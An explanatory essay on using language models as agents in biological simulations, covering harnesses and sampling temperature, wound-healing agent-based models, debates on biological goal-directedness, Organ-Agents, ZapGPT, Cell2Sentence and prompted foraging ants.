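# Language models as agents in biological simulation, and whether a prompt can give a model a goal

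## What does it mean for a cell, a tissue or a language model to have a goal?

A language model can play the part of a living thing in a computer simulation. A researcher tells the model in plain language that it is an ant and what rules ants follow, and an ordinary program moves a simulated ant according to the model's replies. Researchers have done the same with birds, organ systems and the controllers of simulated cells. Whether the simulated ant is trying to find food, and in what sense, depends partly on how language models work and partly on what we mean when we say that a real ant, or a cell inside one, is trying to do something. Biologists have long argued over what we mean by that.

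### Language models and the programs around them

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so a reply builds up one token at a time. Developers have further trained most models in use to follow instructions. The input text is called the prompt. The system prompt is the part that sets the model's standing role and rules. A role prompt describes what the model is, for example an ant, and how it should behave.

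The sampling program usually picks the next token partly by chance, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how much. The model gives each possible token a score z, and the program makes the token's probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the text so far ends with "the ant turns", and the only possible next tokens are "left" with a score of 2, "right" with 1 and "back" with 0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of "left" rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to 51% at T = 2. When T is close to 0, the program picks the highest-scoring token almost every time. At ordinary temperatures, two runs of one simulation with the same prompt can therefore differ from the ant's first turn. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, recommends running several trials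 of every task for this reason. A system that succeeds in 75% of trials succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

A model on its own returns text and keeps no memory between calls. To simulate a walking ant, someone has to write a harness, a program that sends the model observations, carries out the actions it chooses and keeps records. The harness might send the system prompt and an observation such as "food smell ahead and to the left, carrying nothing". The model returns "turn left". The harness turns the ant on its map, works out what the ant would now smell, and calls the model again with this as the next observation. The model has no record of earlier steps unless the harness includes them in the prompt.

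The graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when the run may stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also counts the temperature setting as part of the harness. Usage varies. The glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, classifies the system prompt as "scaffolding" and uses "harness" for the loop that runs the model, while Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms.

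*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a harness as what turns a stateless text-completion engine into a "stateful, goal-directed agent". This definition assumes, without showing, that the resulting agent has a goal, and it attributes that goal to the whole assembly of model and harness. The same question of whether a goal belongs to a part or to the whole comes up in biology.

### Agent-based models, and a wound that closes

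Biologists who build simulations also use the word "agent", but in a much less demanding sense. An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individual units follow local rules and together produce group patterns. *Human interpretable grammar encodes multicellular systems biology models* (Johnson, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program computes each agent's next action from its surroundings and internal state at every time step. A rule can be as simple as "oxygen decreases necrosis" (necrosis is a form of cell death), a sentence that the paper's software translates into an equation. *From genes to germ layers*, a 2026 review of simulated embryo-like cell clusters, does define an agent as a program that acts to meet its "design objective", but a protein or a gene can qualify, and the objective can be simply to proliferate.

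*PDE and agent based simulation approaches to Ischemic Dermal Wound Closure* (Lazebnik and Friedman, 2026), for example, simulates a closing skin wound. A grid covers the wound, which is round, flat and one centimetre in radius, and each square holds at most one cell. Each cell has a type (skin cell, fibroblast or macrophage), a position, a randomly drawn lifespan, a clock and a direction of pressure. Every simulated minute, cells past their lifespan disappear and new cells enter at the rim, pushing inwards. A cell pushed into an occupied square moves the cell there to the next square, and so on until one reaches an empty square. Oxygen and two signalling proteins spread across the grid and affect how many new cells arrive.

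With a normal oxygen supply, the wound closes in 18 days. Under an extreme shortage, it is still open after 30 days, at about 80% of its original radius. These results are averages over 100 runs, since chance plays a part here as well. There is also a version built from differential equations, which needed an added equation for how the wound's edge moves. The agent-based version needs none, because the edge is wherever the cells stop.

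Does the simulated tissue have the goal of closing the wound? It has some feedback, since a larger open area brings in more new fibroblasts and macrophages. But no rule refers to closure, and none of a cell's five properties records the size of the wound.

The example also illustrates biological scales, which are levels of organisation such as molecule, cell, tissue, organ, organism or colony. Almada, Araújo and Patrício (2026), in *Physical models of embryonic epithelial healing*, describe an embryonic wound at several of these scales. At the molecular level, actin and myosin form a ring around the gap and tighten it like a purse-string, within seconds to minutes. Whole cells crawl into the gap more slowly and over longer distances. Tissue-level modellers often leave out individual cells and treat the tissue as a continuous material under stress. In sheets of dog kidney cells, as Lee and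 Wolgemuth (2011) report in *Crawling Cells Can Close Wounds without Purse Strings or Signaling*, wounds still close after experimenters deactivate a whole row of cells at the edge. Lee and Wolgemuth explain this mechanically, by how crawling cells pull on each other, although it can look as if the tissue found another way to close the wound.

### Problem-solving at every level

Some biologists think it is right to describe cells and tissues as having goals. McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, claim that each level of biological organisation, from molecular networks up to swarms, solves problems in its own space. A space is the set of states a system could be in. For a cell these might be patterns of gene activity, for a tissue the shapes it could take, and for an animal the places it could go. Solving a problem means reaching a particular region of that space despite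 obstacles. Following the psychologist William James, they define intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. A bar magnet lacks this ability because an obstacle in the direct path stops it from reaching its counterpart, whereas an intelligent system would keep surveying its surroundings for another route.

Their best evidence comes from embryos and regenerating animals. Tadpoles whose facial organs start in the wrong places still become normal frogs, because the organs travel along unusual paths to their usual positions. Neural crest cells, which help build the face, normally migrate from the back of the embryo towards the belly. When experimenters remove these cells from one region, others move forwards or backwards along the body to fill the gap.

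Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, proposes that a whole influences its parts because a higher level "deforms the option space" of the levels below. The parts still do whatever takes the least energy where they are, but the larger system changes what that is, as tilting a table changes which way a marble rolls. McMillen and Levin give the example of an amphibian's tail grafted onto its flank. The graft slowly turns into a limb, and the cells at the tip become toes, although nothing is wrong in their immediate surroundings and the tail is out of place only in relation to the whole body.

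In *Darwin's agential materials*, Levin (2023) distinguishes having a goal from patterns simply emerging. In Conway's Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on and off according to their neighbours, and shapes called gliders travel across the grid. The game has no setting for a glider's angle of travel, so changing the angle requires finding different rules. A system with feedback has a setpoint, a value to which it returns, and changing the setpoint redirects the system without redesigning its parts. Flatworms may be a living example. They regrow from fragments, and a drug that alters the voltage across their cell membranes makes fragments grow two heads. When the two-headed worms are cut again, they regenerate with two heads.

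McMillen and Levin think talk of a tissue's goals and decisions should be judged by whether it gives better prediction and control than chemistry alone. They do not claim that tissues have experiences. Their example is tadpoles in which either all the pigment cells turn invasive or none do. A computer model of the process suggested a way to make only some of the cells convert, and the experiment produced the first partly converted animals in almost a decade of work. That is a success, but the model described signalling steps, and it is hard to tell how much the vocabulary of decisions contributed.

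### Which things are candidates for a goal

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, think that much of the confusion comes from conflating whether a system is a candidate for having a goal with whether an explanation that mentions goals is useful. Such an explanation can be useful whether or not the system is a candidate.

To test for candidacy, they imagine moving the entity to a random place in its normal environment. If it can keep itself going and reproduce there for some time, it is a candidate. If it can do so only in one particular position within something larger, it is part of a machine, and any goal belongs to the machine.

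| Entity | What happens after the move | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | The cell does not copy it and may break it down | No |
| Chromosome | Copying works inside the nucleus and fails outside it | Only within the nucleus |
| Retrotransposon (DNA that can copy itself to new places in the genome) | It multiplies if it, or another one nearby, encodes the enzymes for copying | Yes, where those enzymes are present |
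| Cell | Many kinds survive and some divide; long motor neurons do not | Often |
| Tissue or organ | It usually dies without careful reconnection, for instance to blood vessels | Rarely |
| Organism | It usually lives on and reproduces | In most cases |
| Insect colony | It carries on, as hives do when beekeepers move them | In many cases |

The answer depends on what counts as the normal environment, which Bourrat and Barron define as whatever the entity routinely exchanges material, energy or information with. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Organoids, miniature organ-like structures grown in a dish, fare no better than organs even though they live outside any body, because an organoid placed at a random spot in the laboratory would die. Bourrat and Barron are also not entirely consistent about whether a candidate must reproduce. In one passage self-maintenance is enough,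 but the summary box also requires reproduction, which would rule out a mule.

The test is meant to be crude. It leaves aside whether a system represents its goal, which the authors regard as unresolved even for a bacterium swimming along a chemical gradient. It also covers only survival and reproduction, although a cheetah's goal, on a shorter timescale, might be to catch a particular gazelle. A system that passes shows only what they call weak teleology, meaning that physics and chemistry could still, in principle, explain everything it does. They see no place in biology for goals that such an explanation could not capture even in principle.

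They contrast algorithmic explanations, which describe a mechanism step by step, with teleonomic ones, which use purpose as a shorthand. An algorithmic account of the heart would fill a book with fluid dynamics and muscle chemistry. The teleonomic account is that the heart is for pumping blood, which is often all anyone needs to know. This shorthand is useful even though a heart fails the relocation test. Treating a gene as if it were trying to maximise its copies has also served evolutionary theory well. Teleonomic explanations take less computation, and they suggest hypotheses, because a biologist who supposes that a structure is for something knows what to test next.

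Descriptions in terms of goals leave things out. People once believed that worker bees exist to serve the queen, which hid a more complicated situation in which the workers collectively control her. People may also come to take the "as if" literally, and the shorthand may fail outside the conditions in which it arose. "The skin makes new cells in order to close the wound" is a fair summary of Lazebnik and Friedman's simulation at normal oxygen levels, but it leaves out that the wound stays open at very low levels, which the step-by-step rules do predict.

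Bourrat and Barron argue partly against Levin, whose language they find ambiguous between systems that really have goals and systems that only behave as if they do. Both sides would judge talk of goals by what it helps a scientist do, but they disagree about what has the goal. McMillen and Levin see a tissue as solving its own problem, whereas Bourrat and Barron would generally credit the organism and regard crediting the part as a fallacy.

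### Four questions about a thermostat

Bourrat and Barron leave artefacts out of their account, and a thermostat would fail their test because it neither maintains itself nor reproduces. Yet a thermostat is the textbook example of a machine that keeps to a target. Levin places simple feedback circuits like it one step above clockwork, because changing their setpoint redirects them, but he warns against crediting thermostats with hopes and dreams.

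Goal-directedness, in the broad sense, is the tendency to act in ways that bring about a particular outcome, including after disturbances. Formal measures each use a different, narrower definition. The broad sense covers at least four questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another, as a thermostat set to 20°C shows.

One test of whether a system has a goal is whether it corrects disturbances. A thermostat does: if someone opens a window and the room cools, it runs the heater until the thermometer reads 20°C again. This is a control loop, a cycle of measuring a system, choosing an action, applying it and measuring again. But the thermostat can respond only by running the heater. It cannot shut the window, and if the heater is too weak the room stays cold, so it does poorly by James's standard of reaching one end through various means.

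Some systems represent the outcome they reach. The position of a thermostat's dial stands for 20°C, and the device compares the room's temperature with it. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a nudge, but nothing in the marble or the bowl represents the bottom. *Neural cellular automata* (Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez, 2025) reviews a less clear case, grids in which every square runs the same small neural network and receives information only from its neighbours. Researchers train the network until a picture, such as a lizard, grows from a single square, and they erase parts of the picture during training so that the grid also learns to repair damage. The trained weights reliably produce the lizard although no square holds a copy of it, and it is not obvious whether that counts as representing it.

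A system can correct errors well and still fail to keep its goal. A thermostat counteracts cold air but does nothing to stop someone from turning its dial. Its effective target can also change while the dial stays where it is. If the dial is set to 20°C and the ageing sensor starts to read two degrees too warm, the thermostat will hold the room at 18°C. A gradual departure from an assigned goal during a long run is called goal drift.

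The thermostat's goal came from the occupant, who chose 20°C, and an engineer, who designed the device to act on that choice. The usual explanation for an organism's goals is natural selection. A language model's goal could come from at least two sources, its prompt and its training. A prompted goal is one stated in the model's input, and a user can replace "keep the colony fed" with "keep the nest cool" without changing the model. A trained objective is the quantity that training optimises by adjusting the model's weights, though the model may not come to pursue it. Developers can add to this objective later through fine-tuning, which is further training on data or rewards for a particular purpose.

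With a language model, each question must also specify which part of the system it is about. The target temperature may be a sentence in the system prompt, the thermometer may belong to the harness, and the choice to switch on the heater may come from the model. A harness that resends the target at every step could make a goal look persistent even if the model alone would have lost it after one call. People also dispute whether any such system has a goal or only behaves as if it does.

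## Where have language models been placed in simulations of living systems?

Researchers have so far put language models in four places in simulations of living things, and the goal is not always in the same place as the model.

| Place of the model | What it receives and returns | Where the goal sits |
|---|---|---|
| One unit in a group, such as an ant or a bird | A role prompt and local observations; returns a move | In the role prompt |
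| An organ system | A patient's recent measurements; returns the next ones | In the training, which rewards accurate forecasts |
| A translator between a person and cells | An instruction; returns a map of forces | In the instruction, and in the scoring that shaped the translator |
| A reader of cell data | A list of active genes; returns another list or an answer | In the question that researchers ask |

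Only in the top row, with its prompted ants and birds, does anyone tell the model to be the living thing.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Virtual Cell*, divide the field differently, into "oracles", which make biological predictions themselves, and "agents", which plan research and operate other tools. The systems that model organs or read cell data are oracles in this sense, even when their makers call them agents. Chandratre, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *MorpheusAI*, describe agents in Li's sense, which write and run tissue simulations but are not part of them. A model prompted to act as an ant fits neither category well, because it doesn't predict biological data or do research.

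### Nine organ systems in intensive care

*Organ-Agents* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) simulates an intensive-care patient with nine language-model programs, called Simulators, one each for the respiratory, blood, coagulation, immune, nervous, cardiovascular, liver, kidney and metabolic systems. The training data came from a Boston hospital's records of 7,134 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 7,895 patients without it.

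All the Simulators start from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. The team fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, less than 1% of the total. Each prompt contains the patient's age, weight and medical history, the system's recent measurements at half-hour intervals, and the drugs given. The Simulator predicts the next value of each measurement, with a confidence between 0 and 1. In one sample, the carbon dioxide pressure in a 53-year-old woman's blood had fallen from 46 to 31 over two and a half hours, and the respiratory Simulator predicted 30 with a confidence of 0.86.

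Training penalises the model for departing from the required text, for the squared gap between the predicted and recorded values, and for misjudged confidence. The target confidence is e^(−|error|), which is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0.61 for a forecast off by 0.5.

At this stage each Simulator works alone, which is a poor picture of a body, where failing kidneys can raise the blood pressure. The second stage of training adds three more programs, built on the same model. The Analyzer writes short notes on trends, for instance that the respiratory rate has risen. The Correlator chooses which measurements from other systems to add to a Simulator's prompt, and it learns by reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program tries out choices and the training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. Its reward is

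reward = (error without the added measurements) − (error with them),

where the error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps. If adding the patient's haemoglobin cuts the respiratory error from 0.20 to 0.15, the reward is 0.05. A small penalty for each added measurement keeps the Correlator from choosing everything.

The Compensator corrects forecasts whose confidence is low, below 0.8 in the sample prompt. Each forecast becomes part of the next prompt, so early mistakes can grow. The published formulas for the Compensator are not quite consistent. It is trained to estimate a squared error, which is never negative and so cannot show whether to raise or lower a forecast. The text also adds this estimate to the forecast, while the pseudocode subtracts it. The Compensator may not make much difference, since removing its log of past corrections raises the cardiovascular error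 only from 0.150 to 0.157.

Chang and colleagues tested the whole system on 4,509 held-out patients over 12 simulated hours. Those patients make up 30% of the total, which matches the validation and test sets combined, so some of them may have influenced choices made during development. The median error grew gradually but stayed below 0.16 in every physiological system. If the team rescaled each measurement to a standard deviation of 1, as the pooling of pH with heart rate suggests, an error of 0.16 is a typical miss of about 0.4 standard deviations. Errors were higher on 22,689 patients from two hospitals in Tianjin, by 20 to 30% in the cardiovascular, respiratory and nervous systems. They increased least in the hepatic and metabolic forecasts.

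Another test used chains of events that run through several organs. In the low-blood-pressure chain, the pressure drops, creatinine and potassium rise as the kidneys fail, the heart slows, and the pressure drops further. The score is the share of events that the simulation reproduces in the right order, with a tolerance of three time steps. It was 0.86 for this chain, 0.79 for one that ends in high blood lactate and 0.84 for one that ends in low blood oxygen. Each score comes from 100 patients chosen because they had at least three events of the chain, so the scores don't measure how often the system would produce such a collapse in a patient who never had one. Fifteen critical-care physicians also rated simulated patients, giving average scores of 3.9 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for coherence between measurements.

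Chang and colleagues compare several language models and several versions of their own system, but they do not compare any of them with a program that just repeats the last value. Such a program would often be very accurate, because hospital laboratories measure many things only now and then, and the team filled the gaps by carrying the last value forward. In the sample with the 53-year-old woman, once the Correlator has added its measurements, five of the respiratory Simulator's six forecasts are identical to the last reading. Without that baseline, it is hard to judge from an error of 0.16 how much physiology the system captures. The event chains are better evidence of this, because a program that repeats the last value would never produce a new event.

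With only a prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 kept to the required format in over 97% of replies, with errors above 0.38. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on only 600 examples, kept to the format in 92.5% of replies, with an error of 0.364. The prompted models tended to generate false changes for stable patients. The gap in accuracy is small, and both commercial models date from 2025, so this is weak evidence that organ simulation needs fine-tuning.

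### Does a forecast of the kidneys do the work of kidneys?

In one respect, the renal Simulator acts as the patient's kidney, since the simulation contains no other. Its forecast becomes the patient's next creatinine level, which other Simulators may receive. The cells in Lazebnik and Friedman's simulated wound also only compute their next state from their current one, and it would be odd to object that they only predict where they will move.

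The two differ because a healthy kidney keeps potassium within a narrow range, whereas the renal Simulator was trained to match hospital records. When a recorded patient's kidneys were failing, the correct prediction was that potassium would rise. A Simulator that tried to keep potassium normal would do worst on the sickest patients. The prompts fit this reading, since they contain instructions to predict each variable of the respiratory system but never describe the model as a pair of lungs. The records also contain the effects of doctors' goals, since 18 of the 24 variables listed under the immune system are drugs against infection that doctors chose to give.

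An accurate Simulator will still reproduce an organ's corrections, because they are in the data. The best test of whether it has learned anything like the organ's regulation would be a disturbance that the records do not contain. *Organ-Agents* comes closest to this with a test of fluid timing in sepsis. It simulated a delay for patients who had received fluids within an hour of diagnosis, and early treatment for patients who had waited three to six hours. It then compared the results with those of similar real patients who had received fluids at the simulated time. Average errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.32, somewhat worse than for ordinary forecasts. This is encouraging, but doctors decide when to give fluids partly by how ill a patient looks, and matching patients on their recorded characteristics cannot fully correct for that.

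### Steering cells with a sentence

Language models have also been placed between a person and simulated cells, rather than in the role of the organism. *Giving Simulated Cells a Voice* (Le, Erikson et al., May 2025) presents a system that turns a one-word instruction into forces on simulated cells. Its successor, described in *ZapGPT* (Le, Erickson et al., September 2025), accepts whole sentences. Levin is a co-author of both papers.

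ZapGPT first uses a relative of the usual language model to convert an instruction, such as "form a cluster", into a sentence embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The May version used an older encoder, BERT, which gave very similar lists even to instructions with opposite meanings. A small neural network, the translator, then turns the list into a force field, a coarse grid of arrows over a 500-by-500-pixel square. The program places 50 round cells at random in the square. For 500 time steps, each cell drifts with the arrows around it and pushes away neighbours that come too close.

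The cells never receive the prompt or its embedding, and they have no rule about clusters. They would move into a corner under the same rules if the arrows pointed there.

At the end of the run, the program draws the cells as dots and sends the picture to a second model, a version of Mistral that accepts images. The query includes the original instruction and asks for a score from 0 to 1 for how well the picture matches the user's goal. The May version, with 100 cells, was cruder. A small image model called Moondream2 had to caption the picture with one word, "clustering" or "scattering", and this caption is the "voice" in that paper's title. A run earned a point if the word matched the instruction.

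The translator improves by simulated evolution. The program starts with five translators with random weights. In each generation, it makes 15 offspring by mixing the weights of two parents and adding random noise, runs a simulation with each of the 20 translators, and keeps the five with the best scores. Fifty generations require about 1,000 simulations and as many queries to the scoring model. Le and colleagues repeated the process from 30 random seeds (different starting points for the random numbers) for each of three grid sizes, always with the instruction "form a cluster".

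Scores rose significantly for all three grids. To check that higher scores meant real clusters, the team ran the best and worst seeds for each grid 30 times each and measured the average distance between cells. The distance fell reliably with the best seeds but changed little or inconsistently with the worst, and on the 5-by-5 grid the worst seed's change was indistinguishable from zero. So the image model's score tracks clustering, and whether evolution finds a good translator depends a good deal on luck.

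In ZapGPT, a person has the goal and states it in the prompt. The scoring model applied that goal during evolution, when its scores decided which translators survived. This was the only control loop, and what remains afterwards is a pattern of arrows. ZapGPT computes this force field from the prompt alone and keeps it fixed for the whole run, so nothing measures the cells as they move or adjusts the forces if they get stuck. If the arrows all point to the centre, a cell pushed aside would drift back, like the marble in its bowl. Levin's image of the tilted table fits the force field fairly well, except that the tilt here comes from outside the cells, whereas in an embryo the higher level consists of the cells themselves.

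### Eight instructions that the translator had not met

Le and colleagues then gave the best translator eight new instructions, four of them with the opposite meaning, and ran each 30 times.

| New instruction | Mean score from the image model | Average distance between cells |
|---|---|---|
| "Assemble the cells" | 0.90 | Fell |
| "Bring all agents into a cluster" | 0.67 | Fell |
| "Can you organize the objects into one cluster" | 0.95 | Fell |
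| "Clustering" | 0.92 | Fell |
| "Could the objects be scattered away" | 0.94 | Rose |
| "Drift apart from one another" | 0.93 | No significant rise |
| "Scatter apart" | 0.69 | Rose |
| "Scattering" | 0.77 | Rose |

All eight scores were significantly above 0.5, and Le and colleagues conclude that the system generalises to unseen instructions, even reversed ones. This is easy to believe for clustering instructions, because an instruction that resembles "form a cluster" gets a similar list of numbers, and the translator turns similar lists into similar fields.

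The scattering of cells is puzzling because the translator received only one list of numbers throughout evolution, and selection never acted on how it would respond to any other. One possible explanation, offered cautiously in the paper, is that the translator picked up some structure in the embeddings that carries over to opposites. The paper makes no strong claim that the system understands the words.

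A more mundane explanation is that in a closed box, almost any field that does not gather the cells in one place will look like scattering. Many of the cells in these runs ended up in several clumps along the edges and in the corners. If cells are spread at random over the square, the average distance between two of them is about 260 pixels. If a field sweeps them into four tight clumps, one in each corner, the average rises to roughly 430, even though the cells are now clustered. Running translators with random weights on the same instructions would help to separate the two explanations, as would testing the winners from all 30 seeds instead of only the best one, but *ZapGPT* reports neither test.

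We can't settle the matter from the image model's scores either. "Drift apart from one another" scored 0.93 although the cells did not move significantly further apart, while "Bring all agents into a cluster" scored only 0.67 although they did gather. The threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary unless we know how the same model scores a picture of cells that nobody has steered. The score evidently works as a signal for breeding better clusters, but it is a poor measure of whether a particular instruction succeeded.

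### Cells written as text

In the fourth use, the model does not steer anything. Cell2Sentence-Scale, from Yale University, Google Research and Google DeepMind, is a family of language models trained on gene activity written out as text. Laboratories can measure which genes are active in a single cell, which produces a table of thousands of numbers. *Teaching machines the language of biology* (van Dijk and Perozzi, 2025) explains that the method turns these numbers into a "cell sentence", a list of the names of the most active genes in order of activity. The list keeps the order but not the exact amounts, so a cell with readings of 50, 30 and 5 for three genes gives the same sentence as one with 500, 30 and 5. According to *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), the earlier Cell2Sentence work found that the conversion loses little information.

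In *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) built the new models on that earlier work. The models have between 410 million and 27 billion weights. They started as general-purpose language models, including Google's Gemma, and were trained further on over a billion tokens of cell sentences, descriptions of samples and scientific papers. Given a cell sentence and a treatment, a model can predict the cell sentence after the treatment, and so how gene activity will change. Van Dijk and Perozzi present this as a way to "ask a cell how it's feeling". The answer comes from a model trained on the records of many cells, and the only information from the cell itself is its list of genes.

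The models' best-known prediction concerns tumours that the immune system overlooks. Cells normally display fragments of their proteins on their surface for immune cells to inspect, which is called antigen presentation. Azizi and Perozzi (2025), in *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, describe a search for a drug that increases antigen presentation only where a little interferon, an immune signalling protein, is already present. The team simulated the effects of over 4,000 drugs on patient samples with some immune activity and on isolated cell lines without any, looking for drugs that would work only in the patient samples. Between 10 and 30% of the hits were already known from the literature. One of the new hits was silmitasertib, which the 27-billion-parameter model predicted would strongly increase antigen presentation in the patient samples but barely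 change it in the cell lines.

The team then tested the prediction on human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation and a low dose of interferon had a modest one, but together they raised it by about 50%. The result held up in repeated experiments. This is the only forecast from any of these systems that anyone has tested on living cells rather than on records or in a simulation. But the test covered only one drug in cultured cells, and Azizi and Perozzi give no success rate for the other candidates, so we can't tell how often such predictions are correct.

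The researchers chose the aim of making tumours visible, and nothing in the work requires the model to want that. They could have asked the same model for drugs that reduce antigen presentation. Its training rewarded it for producing the right cell sentences and answers, regardless of how people might use them. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* rates the Cell2Sentence models as competitive with scGPT, a leading model built for single-cell data, but notes that they need large curated datasets and several expensive stages of training. An earlier attempt by another group, with language models of up to 13 billion weights, did worse than scGPT at recognising cell types.

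### Models at several scales at once

A faithful language-model version of McMillen and Levin's account of biology would need models at two or more scales that affect each other. None of the systems above has this. The nine Simulators in *Organ-Agents* exchange measurements, but they all operate at the scale of organ systems. ZapGPT links a whole pattern to single cells, but it uses a language model only at the scale of the pattern.

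*A Multi-Layered Framework for Modeling Human Biology* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Full-Body AI Agent" in which a coordinator would direct seven agents, one each for molecules, organelles, cells, tissues, organs, organ systems and body systems. The coordinator would take a question, such as how a lung cancer spreads, divide it into tasks for each level, and pass the results up and down the levels until they agree. A claim about an organ would need support from tissue and cell data, and a molecular explanation could be rejected if it made no sense for the whole body.

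This is mostly a design, which Wang and colleagues introduce with the words "we envision". Even if fully built, the cell agent would analyse cells using software for single-cell data. The levels would exchange findings, not physical forces like the pull of a contracting ring on the cells around a wound.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses ideas from biology to organise software and does not simulate anything alive. It has cells, tissues and organs made of language models, and the "cells" even respond to simulated chemical gradients. But each cell is a single model with its own context, and the example of a tissue is a programming team with a planner, a coder and a reviewer. A tissue's boundary limits what its members have permission to do.

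Language models have helped write some of the simulations that join several scales. Chandratre and colleagues mention agents that assemble multiscale models in PhysiCell, a program for simulating tissues. In these simulations, PhysiCell's equations connect the scales, and no language model acts as a molecule, a cell or a tissue. Using language models themselves to coordinate across scales is still mostly a proposal.

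## What happens when an agent's rules are written as a prompt instead of code?

NetLogo, a program for building agent-based models, includes a well-known simulation of ants looking for food, in which a few lines of code control the ants. An ant without food picks up any food where it stands. If there is none, it follows faint traces of pheromone, a scent that ants leave for one another, towards the strongest smell. An ant with food drops pheromone and heads for the smell of the nest. The code also gives the ants small random turns. In *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025) replaced these rules with a role prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept the simulated world.

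The harness calls the model separately for every ant at every step and sends it nothing about earlier steps, so the ants have no memory. The model returns five choices: whether to move forward, which way to rotate, and whether to pick up food, drop food or drop pheromone. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0 so that the same surroundings would nearly always produce the same reply.

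### Nine prompts for an ant

The team's first prompt told the ants, in general terms, to find food, mark the way to it with pheromone and use the nest's scent to get home. The team wanted to see whether GPT-4o could forage from the goal and a few hints, without detailed rules. It could not, so they revised the prompt eight times, keeping the earlier changes each time.

| Prompt | What changed | What the ants then did |
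|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description only | Often moved away from stronger scents and released pheromone at odd moments |
| 2 | With food, nest scent takes priority over pheromone | Did better when carrying food; without food, they circled near the nest |
| 3 | The observation states in words whether the ant is at the nest and carrying food | Picked up and dropped food more reliably |
| 4 | Without food, follow the strongest pheromone | Found food more often where there was a trail |
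| 5 | Directions such as "Left" replace numerical scent readings | Followed scents much more consistently |
| 6 | Release pheromone at food and while carrying it | Laid stronger trails |
| 7 | Use nest scent *only* when carrying food | Stopped going home empty-handed |
| 8 | With no food and no pheromone, move away from the nest and rotate randomly | Explored further, but with a bias in how they turned |
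| 9 | "Random" becomes one of the rotation options | Searched a wider area |

The fifth prompt helped because GPT-4o no longer had to compare three pheromone readings and three nest-scent readings at every step. In the code that Jimenez-Romero (2025) released as *Ants GPT*, the harness makes these comparisons and sends the model only the direction of the strongest scent.

The seventh prompt, which added the single word "only", shows best how a prompt differs from code. If a program contains the rule "if carrying food, follow the nest scent", an ant without food skips it, because an if-statement does nothing when its condition is false. The sixth prompt linked nest scent to carrying food but did not forbid its use at other times, and GPT-4o sometimes sent empty-handed ants home. A model has to produce some action in every case, and it fills gaps in the rules from what it learned in training.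 A programmer who writes a prompt therefore has to anticipate the gaps or find them by watching the ants.

In the journal version of the paper, Jimenez-Romero and colleagues list "high sensitivity to prompt wording" among the weaknesses of their approach. It is hard to tell how sensitive the ants are, because the team describes what the ants did after each revision but gives no food totals for the first eight prompts. The changes also accumulate, so nobody knows whether adding the word "only" to the first prompt would have made any difference.

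### The random turn

Ants with nothing to follow remained a problem until the end. A model without memory, at temperature 0, gives the same reply to the same observation. An ant in an empty area sees nearly the same thing at every step, so if the model replies "left" once, it will probably reply "left" again, and the ant will go in circles. This may be why so many ants stayed near the nest. The coded ants avoid this because a random number generator varies their turns.

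Telling GPT-4o to rotate randomly only partly solved the problem, because it still had to name a direction. With the ninth prompt, GPT-4o could decide when to turn at random by replying "random", and ordinary NetLogo code then turned the ant left or right with equal probability.

Nobody appears to have rerun the ant experiment with newer models. The closest test is by Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, who examined in November 2026 whether a prompt can make a model behave randomly. The four models were GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The prompt described the model as a spin, a unit in a simple theory of magnetism that is either up or down and tends to agree with its four neighbours. The probability that the spin is up should be

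p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2h/T)),

where h is the number of neighbours that are up minus the number that are down, and T is the temperature of the imaginary magnet (not the sampling temperature). If three neighbours are up, one is down and T = 4, then p is 73%, and about 23 of 32 identical queries should produce "up".

Every model returned the more probable state at every temperature. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B worked out the correct probability in their reasoning but still returned the more probable state. One reply included the explanation "I have no random number generator here". According to Wang, raising the sampling temperature changes the wording of the replies but not how often a model picks the less favourable option. When a tool supplied a random number, the models used it correctly. The problem with the eighth ant prompt was therefore probably not specific to GPT-4o.

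In another of Wang's tests, the prompt gave the model a goal but no rule for reaching it. The model had one of three roles, saw the roles of six neighbours, and was told that nobody should share a role with a neighbour. It could use a tool to draw a role at random, with weights it chose, but the prompt did not say when to use the tool. Wang tested the models in a position with one remaining conflict, where any change of role would create more conflicts at first. Claude Opus 5.5 used the tool to change roles anyway in 21 of 96 queries, which can help reach the goal later, while the other three models almost never did. Without the tool, no model changed roles. So at least one recent model can sometimes work out for itself where randomness would be useful, whereas Jimenez-Romero and colleagues had to write that rule into their prompt.

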